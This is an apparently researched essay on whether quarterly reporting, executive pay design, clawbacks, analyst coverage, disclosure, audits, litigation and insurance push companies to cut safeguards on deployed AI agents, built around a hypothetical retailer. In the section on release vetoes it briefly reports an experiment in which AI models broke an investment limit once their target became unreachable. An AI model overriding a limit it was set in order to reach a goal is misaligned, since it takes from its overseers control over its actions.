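On November 24, Wharton business school professors Catherine Schrand, Christina Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert argued that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates its harms. Their critique appeared in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). The SEC's own economic analysis cites Lambert's research, which found that better disclosure lowers the return investors demand, making it cheaper for companies to raise money.

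In early December 2026 the plan was still a proposal. The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the public file on the plan, lists staff meetings with law firms and an investors' group as late as November 24. All three sitting commissioners are Republicans, and Governance Intelligence expected them to have the votes to approve a final rule. If they approve it, companies could start reporting half-yearly as soon as 2027, according to the CFA Institute.

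### How frequent reports discipline and distort

*How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler and colleagues, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which frequent reporting discourages managers from starting bad projects, because share prices respond sooner. But in the model, frequent reporting also makes managers more likely to choose a project that shows results quickly over a better one that takes longer.

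An invented example shows both effects. The retailer can launch its refund agent immediately or test it for a quarter first. It could also buy a different agent that excites its managers but will never pay for itself. The table shows how each choice affects profit, in millions of dollars.

| Choice | First quarter | Second quarter | First half | Later years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +4.0 | +4.5 |
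| Test, then launch | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +5.0 | +5.5 |
| Buy the exciting agent | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

Investors see the retailer's profit but not which choice its managers made. With quarterly reports, launching at once makes the first report look $1.5 million better than testing does. A manager who cares about the share price in spring may launch at once, even though testing is worth $1 million more in total. With half-yearly reports, the two choices look the same, so the manager can test the agent without being penalized.

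Frequent reports have a benefit in the case of the exciting agent. If the retailer reports quarterly, investors see the agent's losses after three months, and the managers may decide not to buy it for fear that the share price will fall. With half-yearly reports, the managers have twice as long before investors can react.

Half-yearly reports protect testing in this example only because its cost and its benefit fall in the same half-year. If the retailer tested in May and June and began saving money in July, the June report would show only the cost. Neither quarterly nor half-yearly reports would show the value of testing in preventing incidents years later.

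A small shortfall would matter almost as much under half-yearly reporting. If the retailer is $1 million short over six months, it still misses by one cent a share. Some shortfalls would cancel out within the half, however. A shipment that arrives in April instead of March lowers first-quarter profit but not first-half profit. A delay from June to July would still cause the same miss as under quarterly reporting.

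### What happened when the rules changed

The strongest evidence that frequent reporting reduces investment comes from US companies between 1950 and 1970, as they moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, compared changes in investment at companies that had started reporting more often with those at companies that had not. According to the SEC's summary, more frequent reporting was associated with an economically large fall in investment, and the researchers concluded that myopia was the best explanation.

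*Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* (Fu et al., 2020), which covers the same period, found that companies that reported more often also produced significantly less innovation. This makes it less likely that frequent reporting had reduced investment only by stopping wasteful projects, since losing those projects should have had little effect on innovation.

Fu and colleagues reported in 2012 that US companies that published results more often between 1951 and 1973 could raise money from shareholders more cheaply. Cheaper money should encourage investment, which makes the fall in investment that Kraft and colleagues found more striking.

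The European evidence is more relevant to safeguards because it concerns everyday spending. Ernstberger and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, studied companies in the European Union that had to switch from half-yearly to quarterly reports. After the switch, the companies showed more signs of real earnings management, including overproduction and unusually low discretionary expenses. Low spending can also reflect efficiency, but efficiency is unlikely to change suddenly because of a reporting rule.

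The main evidence on the other side comes from Britain, which made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found in a 2017 study for the CFA Institute that the requirement had no statistically significant effect on companies' investment. Removing it didn't lead to more investment either, according to *SEC's Semiannual Reporting Proposal*, an article by the advisory firm Stout.

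A study of Singapore by Kajüter and colleagues (2019) also found no sign of short-sighted investment. It compared companies just above and just below the threshold at which quarterly reports became compulsory. The two groups should otherwise have been similar, which makes this one of the better study designs. The requirement lowered the value of smaller companies without clearly giving investors better information. This suggests that quarterly reports can do small companies more harm than good even if they don't make managers short-sighted.

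### Why the studies disagree

The British rule was a weak test of earnings pressure. Companies only had to describe important events and their general financial position, and many published no sales or profit figure. A report without a profit figure gives managers no profit target to meet. The American Form 10-Q, by contrast, requires full financial statements.

Little changed when Britain dropped its quarterly reporting rule, either. Stout reports that more than 90% of companies kept issuing quarterly reports because investors still wanted them. With so few companies stopping, even a large effect on them could be hard to detect. Those companies also chose to stop, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

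The studies also measured different things. If a company kept building factories but postponed training or maintenance to reach a target, the European study would detect the change, but a study of investment would not. That difference matters for AI agents, because red-teaming and human review are mostly everyday expenses. Cohen Milstein's *SEC to Propose Rule Easing Financial Reporting Frequency from Quarterly to Semiannual* (2025) cites *The Wall Street Journal* columnist James Mackintosh, who argued that quarterly reporting can't be much of an obstacle to long-term investment because US technology companies were putting nearly $400 billion into AI projects in 2025. But Stein's model would not predict cuts to data centers, because investors can see them.

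The age of the American evidence is another reason for caution. In the 1950s investors had few other sources of news about a company, so an extra report probably changed more than it would today. All the studies that found harm also looked at companies that began reporting more often, rather than less often. Analysts and fund managers have since built their work around quarterly figures, and they may keep asking for them even if the law no longer requires them. The European and early American results make it plausible that frequent reporting causes some myopia, but they are a poor guide to how much of it would disappear if the United States made quarterly reporting optional.

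### Companies' own forecasts

Earnings guidance is a company's public forecast of its own profit. No law requires it, and the SEC's proposal would leave companies free to issue it every quarter. A company could therefore stop filing quarterly reports and still set itself a quarterly target.

*Earnings Guidance and Managerial Myopia* (Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2005) compared companies that issued quarterly guidance regularly with companies that did so only occasionally. The regular guiders spent significantly less on research. They met or beat the analyst consensus more often, but their profits grew more slowly in the long run. Guidance could have made their managers short-sighted, but the pattern could also arise because steady, mature companies find their profits easier to predict and have less need for research. The study therefore doesn't show that a company would spend more on research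 if it stopped issuing guidance.

Guidance can also relieve pressure. If the retailer's finance chief warns in time that profit will be 50 cents a share, analysts will probably lower their forecasts from 51 cents, and the retailer can meet the consensus without cutting anything. The share price may fall on the day of the warning instead. Managers who guide every quarter have more chances to lower the target, but they also stake their credibility on the number, so a miss is more embarrassing.

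Any board can end quarterly guidance without waiting for the SEC. Managers would then no longer have to meet their own forecast, though they would still face a target because analysts can forecast profit without the company's help.

### What it would mean for AI agents

The effect on an agent's safeguards would depend on how much a company continued to publish.

| What the company does | Quarterly profit target | Chances for outsiders to learn of trouble |
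|---|---|---|
| Keeps filing Form 10-Q | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Files Form 10-S but still announces quarterly profit | Mostly unchanged | Fewer |
| Files Form 10-S and announces nothing in between | Gone for the first and third quarters | Fewest |

Cohen and colleagues expect many companies that switch to half-year reporting to keep announcing quarterly results, at least at first, and think smaller companies are more likely to stop. The SEC assumed 1,195 half-year reports a year in its paperwork estimates, or one for every five companies that file annual reports, but it says it cannot predict how many companies would switch.

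The option in the middle row is the least promising for safety. A company that announces a quarterly profit keeps the number that managers are afraid to miss but drops the accountant's review and the legally required discussion of results and risks. Austria's experience suggests that companies would use the freedom to disclose less. After it relaxed its rules on quarterly reports, few companies stopped publishing them entirely, but most left out the explanatory notes.

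A company in the last row would have less reason to rush an agent into service by the end of March or September. But it would still have to meet its annual target, and signs of real cuts are stronger around annual targets than quarterly ones.

Outsiders would also wait longer to hear of failures. Suppose an agent at a large company starts paying false invoices in January, and the losses grow large enough to matter to investors. The company's first-quarter report is due around May 10, while a half-year report would be due around August 9. Companies must announce certain events promptly, but Shadow SEC (2026), a group of law professors who oppose the plan, points out that US companies have no general duty to disclose important news as soon as it arises. A company that reported half-yearly would also no longer need the accountants' spring review, which might catch the false invoices before the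 company does.

This loss would be small for most agents, because companies only have to report what is material to investors. An agent that wrongly denies refunds to a few thousand customers would not appear in either kind of report. Many small companies are already exempt from updating their list of risks each quarter.

The indirect loss could be larger, because companies that report less often may also lose analysts. British companies that moved to half-yearly reports after 2014, and published nothing voluntarily in between, lost some of theirs. Bradley and colleagues found that workplace injuries rose after companies lost analysts for unrelated reasons. If analysts also ask about failed AI agents, a company that reports less often may face fewer such questions, and small companies would suffer most because they already have few analysts.

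Half-yearly reporting would make no difference to OpenAI, which has no listed shares, and it would not slow the race between developers. Among companies that use agents, the case for the change is strongest for small firms whose investors learn little from quarterly figures and whose managers would otherwise rush a launch by a few weeks, but nobody has shown that many such firms exist.

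## Would longer-dated pay, different owners or stronger boards help?

Longer-dated pay would probably help. Chief executives cut investment when they will soon be able to sell shares, and companies whose shareholders narrowly voted for longer-term pay later spent more on research. But such pay mainly protects the company's own long-run value, so it does less for customers harmed by a weak safeguard. The evidence on owners and analysts is mixed, and nobody seems to have tested how pay or board rules affect the deployment of AI agents.

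### When shares vest

Companies pay executives partly in shares and in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Executives usually have to wait several years for these to vest, after which they can sell the shares or use the options.

In Stein's model, managers cut investment too much because they will soon sell shares at today's price. Researchers can't test this just by looking at when executives sell, because an executive who knows that business is getting worse may sell shares and cut investment for the same reason. Vesting dates avoid much of this problem because boards typically set them years ahead, when nobody knows what investment opportunities the company will have in a particular quarter. Executives often sell when shares vest, to spread their risk or pay the tax, and they know the date in advance.

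Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, examined 26,724 observations from 2006 to 2010, each covering one US chief executive in one quarter. An average of $785,000 in shares and options vested per quarter, though nothing vested in 62% of quarters. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of total assets a year, or about $1.8 million for a company with the median $856 million in assets.

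In the same quarters, companies were more likely to issue optimistic profit guidance and to beat the analyst consensus narrowly, but no more likely to beat it by a wide margin. Executives' share sales were concentrated just after the optimistic guidance. The average executive also held $5.7 million of unvested equity, which limits the long-run damage a rational executive would do.

The result held when Edmans and colleagues counted only equity granted at least two years earlier. Forecasting that far ahead would have been difficult, so it is less likely that boards had scheduled vesting for times when good projects would run out. Other costs and sales growth did not improve, as they might have if executives had been cutting waste. Neither test shows that the abandoned projects were worthwhile. In *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, Edmans (2019) explains that long-run share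 returns could not settle this, because many other decisions affect them. According to Aghamolla and colleagues, a 2022 study by Edmans, Fang and Huang found modest long-run losses from such distortions.

### When companies ended the wait early

An accounting rule adopted in 2004 required US companies to deduct the cost of stock options from profit, including unvested options they had already granted. Companies could avoid the charge on these older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 companies that did so. At these companies, chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%.

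The date the rule took effect depended on when a company's financial year ended. Companies with a December year-end had to comply from January 2006, and those with a May year-end from June 2006. The first group therefore mostly brought vesting forward in 2005 and the second in 2006, although the companies were otherwise similar. Researchers can use this difference in timing to separate the effect of early vesting from changes in the wider economy, which would have affected both groups at once.

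Early vesting led the median company to cut investment by $14 million. Companies then reported higher profits and beat analysts' forecasts more often. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

The episode also shows that if a board can waive the waiting period on long-dated pay, it may do so under earnings pressure. These companies gave up their executives' long-term incentives to avoid a charge against reported profit.

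### Close votes on long-term pay

*Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) examines what happened when shareholders voted on proposals to make executives' pay more long-term. Of 808 proposals between 1997 and 2012, 65 came within five percentage points of the threshold for passing, including one at the telecommunications company Lucent that passed with 50.1%. Companies where a proposal narrowly passed were similar beforehand to those where one narrowly failed, so chance probably decided these close votes.

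When a shareholder proposal for long-term pay narrowly passed, the share price rose 1.14% more on the day of the vote than when one narrowly failed. Two to four years later, operating profit was higher by 0.9% of assets. Research spending rose by about 0.4% of assets, roughly a tenth of its average level. The votes did not bind the boards, but long-term pay increased afterwards.

This is some of the best evidence that longer-dated pay benefits owners, although it comes from companies that activist shareholders had targeted and may not apply to others. The evidence that it benefits customers is weaker. Flammer and Bansal used an index that counts a company's good practices toward different groups. The scores for employees and the environment rose clearly, but the rise for customers was too small to distinguish from zero. The index also does not subtract harms, so a higher score does not mean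 fewer accidents.

The companies also produced more patents that were either unusually influential or unusually little cited. Long-term pay seems to have made managers more willing to take risks in research. At a company that uses AI agents, such pay could encourage more ambitious agents as well as more careful testing.

### Why clawbacks can shift cuts into operations

A clawback lets the board recover pay that executives received because of misstated accounts. The usual trigger is a restatement, in which the company corrects accounts it has already published. US stock exchanges made clawback policies compulsory in 2023, but many companies had already adopted them voluntarily.

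In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) paired 236 companies that had adopted clawbacks by 2009 with similar companies that had not. The adopters made less use of accounting estimates that raised profit, but their discretionary spending fell by about 2.4% of assets relative to the other companies. Among the adopters, 58% moved from accrual to real earnings management, compared with 30% of the others, and total earnings management did not fall.

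Suppose the retailer from the earlier sections needs another $1 million of profit. If its finance chief sets the estimate of unpaid bills too low, the company may later have to restate its accounts, and the board can claw back the finance chief's bonus. If the finance chief postpones $1 million of staff training instead, there is nothing to restate, because the retailer did spend less. The clawback therefore makes postponing training the safer way for the finance chief to raise profit.

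Clawbacks may also increase the reward for cutting, because the share price responds more strongly to reported profit when investors trust it more. In the simplified version of Stein's model, raising the response from $4 to $5 of market value per dollar of unexpected profit increases the manager's borrowing from $2 million to $2.5 million and the long-run loss from $1 million to about $1.56 million.

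The shift happened mainly at companies with strong growth prospects or many short-term institutional owners, where missing a target is especially damaging. Adopters that made more real cuts had higher profits and share returns at first, but the advantage disappeared after three years. Matching similar companies cannot rule out that some adopted clawbacks just as other pressures on them were changing. Still, the result suggests that stricter accounting rules could make companies more tempted to save money on an agent's safeguards.

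### What happens when analysts leave?

Stricter monitoring can have the same side effect. Irani and Oesch's *Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management* (2014) studied 1,266 companies that lost analysts after 13 brokerage mergers, for reasons unrelated to their own business. These companies made fewer unusual cuts to discretionary spending than similar companies did, and relied more on accounting adjustments. The change was concentrated at companies that had fewer analysts to begin with, where losing one mattered more.

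Analysts therefore seem to push managers toward real cuts, both by setting a target and by making accounting tricks riskier. *M&A-Induced Shifts in Earnings Management* (Feng, Tunyi and Tolikas, 2026) found a similar shift from accounting tricks to real cuts at companies that had just bought another business, and the shift was stronger where analysts watched more closely. *Living up to Analyst Expectations* (Shore, 2023) used brokerage mergers to study changes in the forecasts themselves, and found that companies' profits moved one for one with the forecasts, mainly through accounting adjustments. Higher forecasts may therefore affect managers' behavior differently than closer scrutiny does.

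Evidence on the other effects of analysts is mixed. Chen, Harford and Lin (2014) found that after companies lost analysts, chief executives received more excess pay and were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value. Bradley and colleagues found that injuries also increased after companies lost analysts. But Adhikari (2016), in *Causal Effect of Analyst Following on Corporate Social Responsibility*, concluded that analysts make companies less socially responsible.

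Differences in what analysts pay attention to may explain some of the disagreement. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Innovation* found that innovation fell after Chinese companies lost analysts, mainly because of the loss of those who wrote about innovation. By analogy, analysts might protect an agent's safeguards if they ask how often it fails, and endanger them if they only forecast profit.

### Patient owners and protected managers

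Several findings favor patient owners. Bushee linked fast-trading institutions to research cuts. Edmans and colleagues found that vesting generally had a weaker effect on investment at companies with more large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current profit. Abdulsalam found that companies treated employees better after losing analysts, but that the improvement was smaller at companies with short-term investors.

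Pressure from impatient investors can also remove waste. In *Innovation under Pressure*, Almeida, Fos and colleagues looked again at companies that would have just missed the consensus without a share buyback. Over the next year, these companies spent less on research than those that would have just met it anyway, yet their new patents were more valuable and received more citations. Companies with a poor record of turning research into patents made the cuts, while more efficient ones kept up their spending.

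It would be harder to cut an agent's safeguards as efficiently. A research manager can judge which teams are productive by their past patents, but a reviewer who has found no errors this year may be useless or may have had few to find.

Taking a company private would remove the analyst consensus but also some scrutiny. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, and attributed the difference to closer attention from the media and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at the listed companies.

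Some companies stay listed but give their founders shares with extra votes. A founder who owns 10% of the shares, with ten votes per share against one for everybody else's, has about 53% of the votes. As with Anthropic's founders, this control can be used to test carefully or to launch hastily, even if other shareholders object. This founder would bear only 10% of the loss in share value if an agent failed.

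Research on takeover defenses, which also protect managers, is mixed on whether this protection does more good than harm. Almeida and colleagues cite one study in which companies with more defenses produced more patents, and another in which laws against takeovers led to fewer. Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, in *The Vote Is Cast*, studied close shareholder votes on proposals to improve corporate governance. Adopting a proposal raised shareholder value by 2.8%, and the share price reacted more at companies with more takeover defenses. Capital spending and acquisitions then fell while long-run performance improved, which suggests protected managers had been spending too much. None of these studies directly tests shares with extra votes.

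### Shares that vest after an agent's failures surface

The retailer's board could require executives to keep their shares until any serious fault in an agent they launched would probably have been discovered. For wrong refunds, a year or two might be enough. The damage from dismissing the staff who could take over from the agent might take much longer to appear. The requirement should continue after an executive leaves, because otherwise executives could avoid it by resigning.

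The studies of vesting support this design and also suggest that the shares should vest in many small portions. In the simplified version of Stein's model, a manager who puts a weight of 0.2 on the share price in one quarter, and none in the next seven, destroys $1 million of long-run value. If the same weight is spread evenly over the eight quarters, the total loss is about $0.08 million, though this figure again depends on how steeply the damage grows.

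The findings on vesting cover research and capital spending, so applying them to safeguards is an extrapolation. The studies also measured the incentives of chief executives, who rarely decide how many clerks check refunds.

An executive could get around the rule by delaying bad news, or by cutting monitoring so that faults surface only after the shares have vested. Edmans and colleagues cite a related study showing that chief executives move news announcements into the months when their equity vests. The board could also waive the waiting period, as hundreds of companies did before the 2004 accounting rule took effect. To prevent this, the retailer could require a shareholder vote on any early vesting.

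### Bonuses that fall after serious incidents

The board could also reduce bonuses when an agent causes serious harm. Many companies already tie some executive pay to social or environmental goals. Flammer, Hong and Minor report that the share of S&P 500 companies doing so rose from 12% in 2004 to 37% in 2013. They found that after adopting such goals, companies took a longer-term view, rose in value and received better ratings for social and environmental performance. The goals covered a wide range of behavior, so applying these findings to agent incidents is an extrapolation.

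A penalty for rare disasters would have to be very large. In the earlier example of a company two cents short, cutting safeguards raised the chance of an incident in the quarter from 1% to 3%. If an incident costs the executive $1 million in bonus, the extra two percentage points of risk cost the executive $20,000 on average. Srinivasan's figures imply that an executive with a $1 million salary loses about $70,000 in bonus for each quarter the company misses the consensus. The penalty for an incident would have to exceed $3.5 million to outweigh that loss.

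It may therefore be better to base part of the bonus on how well staff handle events that happen often. For example, it could depend on how many planted errors the retailer's reviewers catch and how quickly staff in drills can switch the agent off and answer customers themselves.

The most obvious way to protect the bonus is to hide incidents. Chan and colleagues mention a similar worry, that managers may avoid restating accounts so as not to trigger clawbacks. *Clawback enforcement heterogeneity and the horizon of executive pay* notes that companies seldom enforce clawbacks relative to how often they restate their accounts, and that powerful managers can resist a restatement. Such managers could likewise insist that an agent's failure was too minor to count.

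The board can make hiding an incident cost a manager more than reporting it. If reporting one costs the manager $200,000, and the board would discover a hidden one a quarter of the time, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $800,000. Someone whose bonus is not at stake should decide which incidents are serious.

### A safeguard budget that only the board can cut

The clawback study suggests protecting safeguards directly, because managers who can no longer adjust the accounts may look for savings in operations. Chang also found that earnings pressure was less closely linked to web tracking at companies where a board committee oversaw privacy, though that finding rests on very few cases. The retailer's board could set aside money for reviewing, testing and monitoring agents, and forbid managers to spend less without its approval. It should do this when it approves the annual budget, since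 the evidence of real cuts is stronger for annual targets than for quarterly ones.

It is unclear whether a board would resist pressure better than its managers. Boards pay executives less when earnings miss forecasts, so some boards may be as eager to reach the target as the managers are.

Managers could also weaken the safeguards without cutting the budget. If the agent's workload doubles and the budget stays the same, the retailer spends half as much on checking each action. Managers could also charge unrelated staff to the budget, or cut something outside it, such as the team that would take over if the agent failed. The board should therefore set minimums for safeguard work as well as spending, such as the share of large refunds that people check and the time they have for each. It should also let managers drop checks that tests show to be useless, or the protected budget could become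 wasteful.

### A release veto outside the profit-earning unit

Finally, the retailer could let someone outside the customer-service division veto the release of an agent, a power that Anthropic's trust does not have. This proposal has the least evidence behind it. Earnings pressure was less strongly linked to injuries where unions were strong, which suggests that people with independent power can protect safety. But visits from managers under earnings pressure seemed to make safety worse. The person with the veto should therefore have no bonus tied to profit, and only the board should be able to dismiss them.

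Managers could avoid the veto by calling a launch a trial and gradually giving the agent more work. They could also get approval with an easy sales or cost target and make the target harder later. In the experiment by Ling and colleagues, AI models that had obeyed an investment limit broke it once the target became unreachable. Managers should therefore need new approval whenever they give the agent more authority, a harder target or a new underlying model.

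A veto can also cause too much delay. If the person who holds it takes the blame for failures but gets no credit for useful launches, refusing is that person's safest choice, even when customers would benefit from the agent. Managers should be able to appeal to the board, with both sides giving their reasons in writing.

The board could instruct the person with the veto to count customers' losses as well as the company's. That could stop a launch like case B, in which customers lost more than the retailer gained. Even patient shareholders would have little financial reason to want such an instruction.

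## Would disclosure, audits, liability or insurance help?

Disclosure would probably help if companies had to report how well their safeguards work, not just what they cost. US mines became safer after their owners had to include safety records in their financial reports. Stricter financial audits alone could backfire, because managers who can no longer adjust the accounts may cut spending instead. Liability and insurance can make a company pay for future harm, but they work poorly when the damage exceeds the company's assets or nobody can estimate the risk. Current AI rules mostly apply to developers and would rarely reveal that a company had cut safeguards to reach a profit target.

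### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Twenty-nine miners died in April 2010 when West Virginia's Upper Big Branch coal mine exploded. Inspectors had cited the mine for safety violations more than 600 times in the 18 months before, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. Congress responded with a provision in the Dodd–Frank financial reform act. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) implemented that provision. It requires mine operators that report to the SEC to list deaths, safety violations and related legal actions in their regular financial reports. They must also file a separate notice when the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects US mines, issues them certain serious orders.

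The safety records were already public on the inspectors' website, so the rule mainly made investors more likely to see them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the rule reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. An earlier conference version of the paper put both reductions at about 11%.

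The rule also seems to have lowered productivity by 0.9%, although the conference version called the evidence for this only suggestive. At a hypothetical mine with 500 workers and 15 injuries a year, these figures would mean two fewer injuries and lost output equal to the work of four or five people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the injuries are.

Investors reacted to the new notices. When a violation appeared in a company's notice to the SEC as well as on the inspectors' website, the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when it appeared only on the website, and mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much. These reactions gave managers a financial reason to avoid violations.

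The study covered 151 mine owners that file with the SEC. In *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the law professor Woody objects that the rule leaves out mining companies that don't file with the SEC, though their workers need protection too. A similar rule for AI agents would not cover family-owned retailers or, for now, OpenAI.

### What should a company report about its agents?

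The mine rule relied on records that government inspectors had already collected. No agency routinely inspects ordinary companies' AI agents, so a retailer would have to report on its own.

The simplest rule would require companies to report spending on safeguards as a separate item. This would probably help only a little, since US companies have reported research spending separately for decades and some still cut it to reach profit targets. But Tong and Zhang found that investors placed a lower value on companies that made such cuts, so making cuts visible probably deters some managers.

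A spending figure can also mislead, for the same reasons that a protected budget can. A growing workload or unrelated staff costs may hide a cut, while better software could make a real cut harmless. If investors reward high spending without knowing what it achieves, companies may spend too much on safeguards that look impressive, as in Bebchuk and Stole's model of visible investment.

The mine rule avoids much of this problem because companies report violations and deaths rather than safety budgets. The equivalent for an agent would be to report serious incidents and the test results that could also determine bonuses, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Serious incidents are rare, so the test results would reveal a cut in safety spending sooner.

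### Stricter checks on the accounts

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US corporate accounting rules after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, studied 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. Accrual earnings management increased steadily until the law passed and then declined. Real earnings management, which changes a company's operations rather than its accounting, declined before the law and increased afterwards, and discretionary spending was unusually low after 2002. Companies that narrowly reached an earnings target showed the same shift from accounting adjustments to real actions.

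The law may not have caused the shift. It took effect just after the scandals, when executives had seen others prosecuted and publicly disgraced. Cohen and colleagues say they cannot separate these influences.

Later studies disagree about how large the shift was, or whether it happened at all. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but had "mixed success" reproducing the results, and the trends depended partly on how they designed the test. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* found that real earnings management fell after the new regulations, in both the short and the long run. The idea that stricter accounting leads to real cuts is still plausible, partly because companies that adopted clawbacks made a similar shift. But Sarbanes–Oxley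 is weaker evidence for it than its fame suggests.

An audit of spending on safeguards for AI agents does not show whether the safeguards work. An accountant can confirm that the retailer spent $3 million on them without knowing whether its clerks had time to read the refund requests. A safety auditor would have to test the clerks and the alarms. The auditor should also sample records from the whole year, because if the audit always took place in December, the retailer could halve its review team in March and rebuild it in November.

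### Spreading the cost over several years

Another remedy is to have companies capitalize more of their spending, so that cutting it does less to help them reach this year's target.

A change in UK accounting rules provided an unplanned test of this. Until UK companies moved to international accounting standards, mostly in 2005, they could choose whether to capitalize the cost of developing new products. After the move, they had to capitalize it if the project met certain conditions, such as being technically feasible. *R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency* (Oswald, Ryu and Zarowin, 2023) compared 134 companies that had to start capitalizing with 141 that continued to expense everything, generally because their projects did not qualify.

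The table shows how often companies cut research and development, counting only those that could reach the analyst consensus by doing so and would otherwise have missed it.

| Companies | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Started to capitalize | 62.8% | 39.7% |
| Continued to expense | 50.0% | 62.0% |

The increase in the second row could be due to chance, but the decrease in the first row is unlikely to be. When the target was to avoid a loss, cuts also became much less common among the companies that switched.

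To reach their targets, the companies that switched still reduced the research expense in their accounts almost as often as before, in 56.8% of cases, but now partly by capitalizing a larger share of what they spent. Oswald and colleagues also found that these companies invested more efficiently afterwards, mainly those that had made fewer real cuts. So the rule gave managers more room to adjust the accounts and less reason to damage the business. The accounting rule may not explain the whole difference between the two groups, however, because the first included many computer companies and the second many medical companies.

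Capitalization would protect some of an agent's safeguards better than others. Suppose the retailer plans $1.2 million of red-teaming. Postponing the tests raises this quarter's profit by $1.2 million if the retailer expenses the cost, but by at most $75,000 if it capitalizes the cost and spreads it over four years. US rules already allow companies to capitalize some testing before launch. Capitalizing human review would be hard to justify, because checking today's refunds creates nothing that lasts until next year. Capitalization would therefore do little to protect review, monitoring and standby staff, which are among the easiest safeguards to cut.

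### When shareholders can sue

Shareholders can rarely win a lawsuit just by showing that a spending cut was unwise, because US courts give managers wide freedom to make business decisions. But managers who cut spending to reach a target may have to explain the higher profit to investors. If they call a harmful cut an efficiency gain, shareholders can sue them for misleading the market.

The drug and medical device company Hospira began a cost-cutting program in 2009 that its managers said would remove duplicate and underperforming units. In a 2011 lawsuit, shareholders alleged that the company had gutted quality control to increase short-term profit, and that product quality had suffered by the time regulators found the problems. Hospira settled for $60 million in 2014. The settlement does not prove the allegations, but a company might make the same kind of cut to an AI agent's safeguards.

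*Does litigation encourage or deter real earnings management?* (Huang, Roychowdhury and Sletten, 2020) tested whether the threat of such lawsuits discourages real cuts. In July 1999, a federal appeals court covering California and eight other western states unexpectedly made shareholder lawsuits harder to bring. Shareholders now had to show that managers had acted with "deliberate recklessness", not just recklessness. Filings in those states fell by 43% in the second half of the year but rose by 14% in the rest of the country.

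Over the next four years, real earnings management rose modestly at companies based in those states relative to companies elsewhere, by about 10% of a standard deviation. The increase was larger at companies whose managers made unusually optimistic statements, which fits the idea that lawsuits deter cuts by making it riskier to disguise them.

The collapse of technology shares in 2000 is an obvious alternative explanation, since many technology companies are in California. Huang and colleagues controlled for economic growth and unemployment in each state and found no difference in trends before the ruling. They also found that real earnings management increased after other legal changes that made it harder for shareholders to sue. Liao and Ouyang (2019), in *Shareholder litigation risk and real earnings management*, likewise concluded that the threat of litigation restrains the practice.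 Rjiba, Elmawazini and colleagues, in *Federal judge ideology and real earnings management*, found less of it in regions more likely to have mostly liberal judges, where companies presumably face a greater risk of lawsuits.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Litigation Encourage or Deter Real Earnings Management?* explains that the result could have gone the other way. Lawsuits also discourage accounting tricks, so managers might have turned to real cuts instead. Litigation has drawbacks too. Huang and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which innovation increased when the threat of lawsuits fell.

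A disclosure rule could strengthen this deterrent. If the retailer had to tell investors how it supervises its agent, a false answer could lead to a lawsuit. Without such a rule, the retailer's safest course is to say nothing specific. Even a successful lawsuit would compensate shareholders, not the customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refused.

### Bringing future harm into this quarter's accounts

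Liability to customers and other outsiders addresses that gap by making the company pay for the harm it causes them. In the earlier example, a company two cents short of its target gained slightly from cuts that raised the chance of an incident by one percentage point. If it also had to compensate outsiders, an incident would cost it $300 million instead of $150 million. The cuts would then add $3 million to its expected loss, about twice the lasting saving, and a patient owner would keep the safeguards.

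Even when a company is liable for harm, a manager worried about this quarter might still cut safety precautions, because the expected loss doesn't appear in the accounts until an incident happens, and a lawsuit can then take years. Hospira, for example, settled a lawsuit five years after it began cutting costs.

Insurance can bring the cost forward. Suppose an insurer covers the full $300 million and charges a premium equal to the expected loss. If the insurer notices the cuts immediately, it raises the quarter's premium by $3 million. That is more than the $2.75 million the cuts added to the quarter's pre-tax profit, so the company ends up further from its target than before the cuts.

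Insurance helps only if the premium changes quickly when the company changes its own safeguards. Business insurance policies commonly run for a year. If the insurer checks safeguards only at renewal, a manager can cut them just afterwards and gain up to a year of higher profit. To prevent this, the policy could require the company to report any reduction in review or testing, and allow the insurer to raise the premium or withdraw cover during the year.

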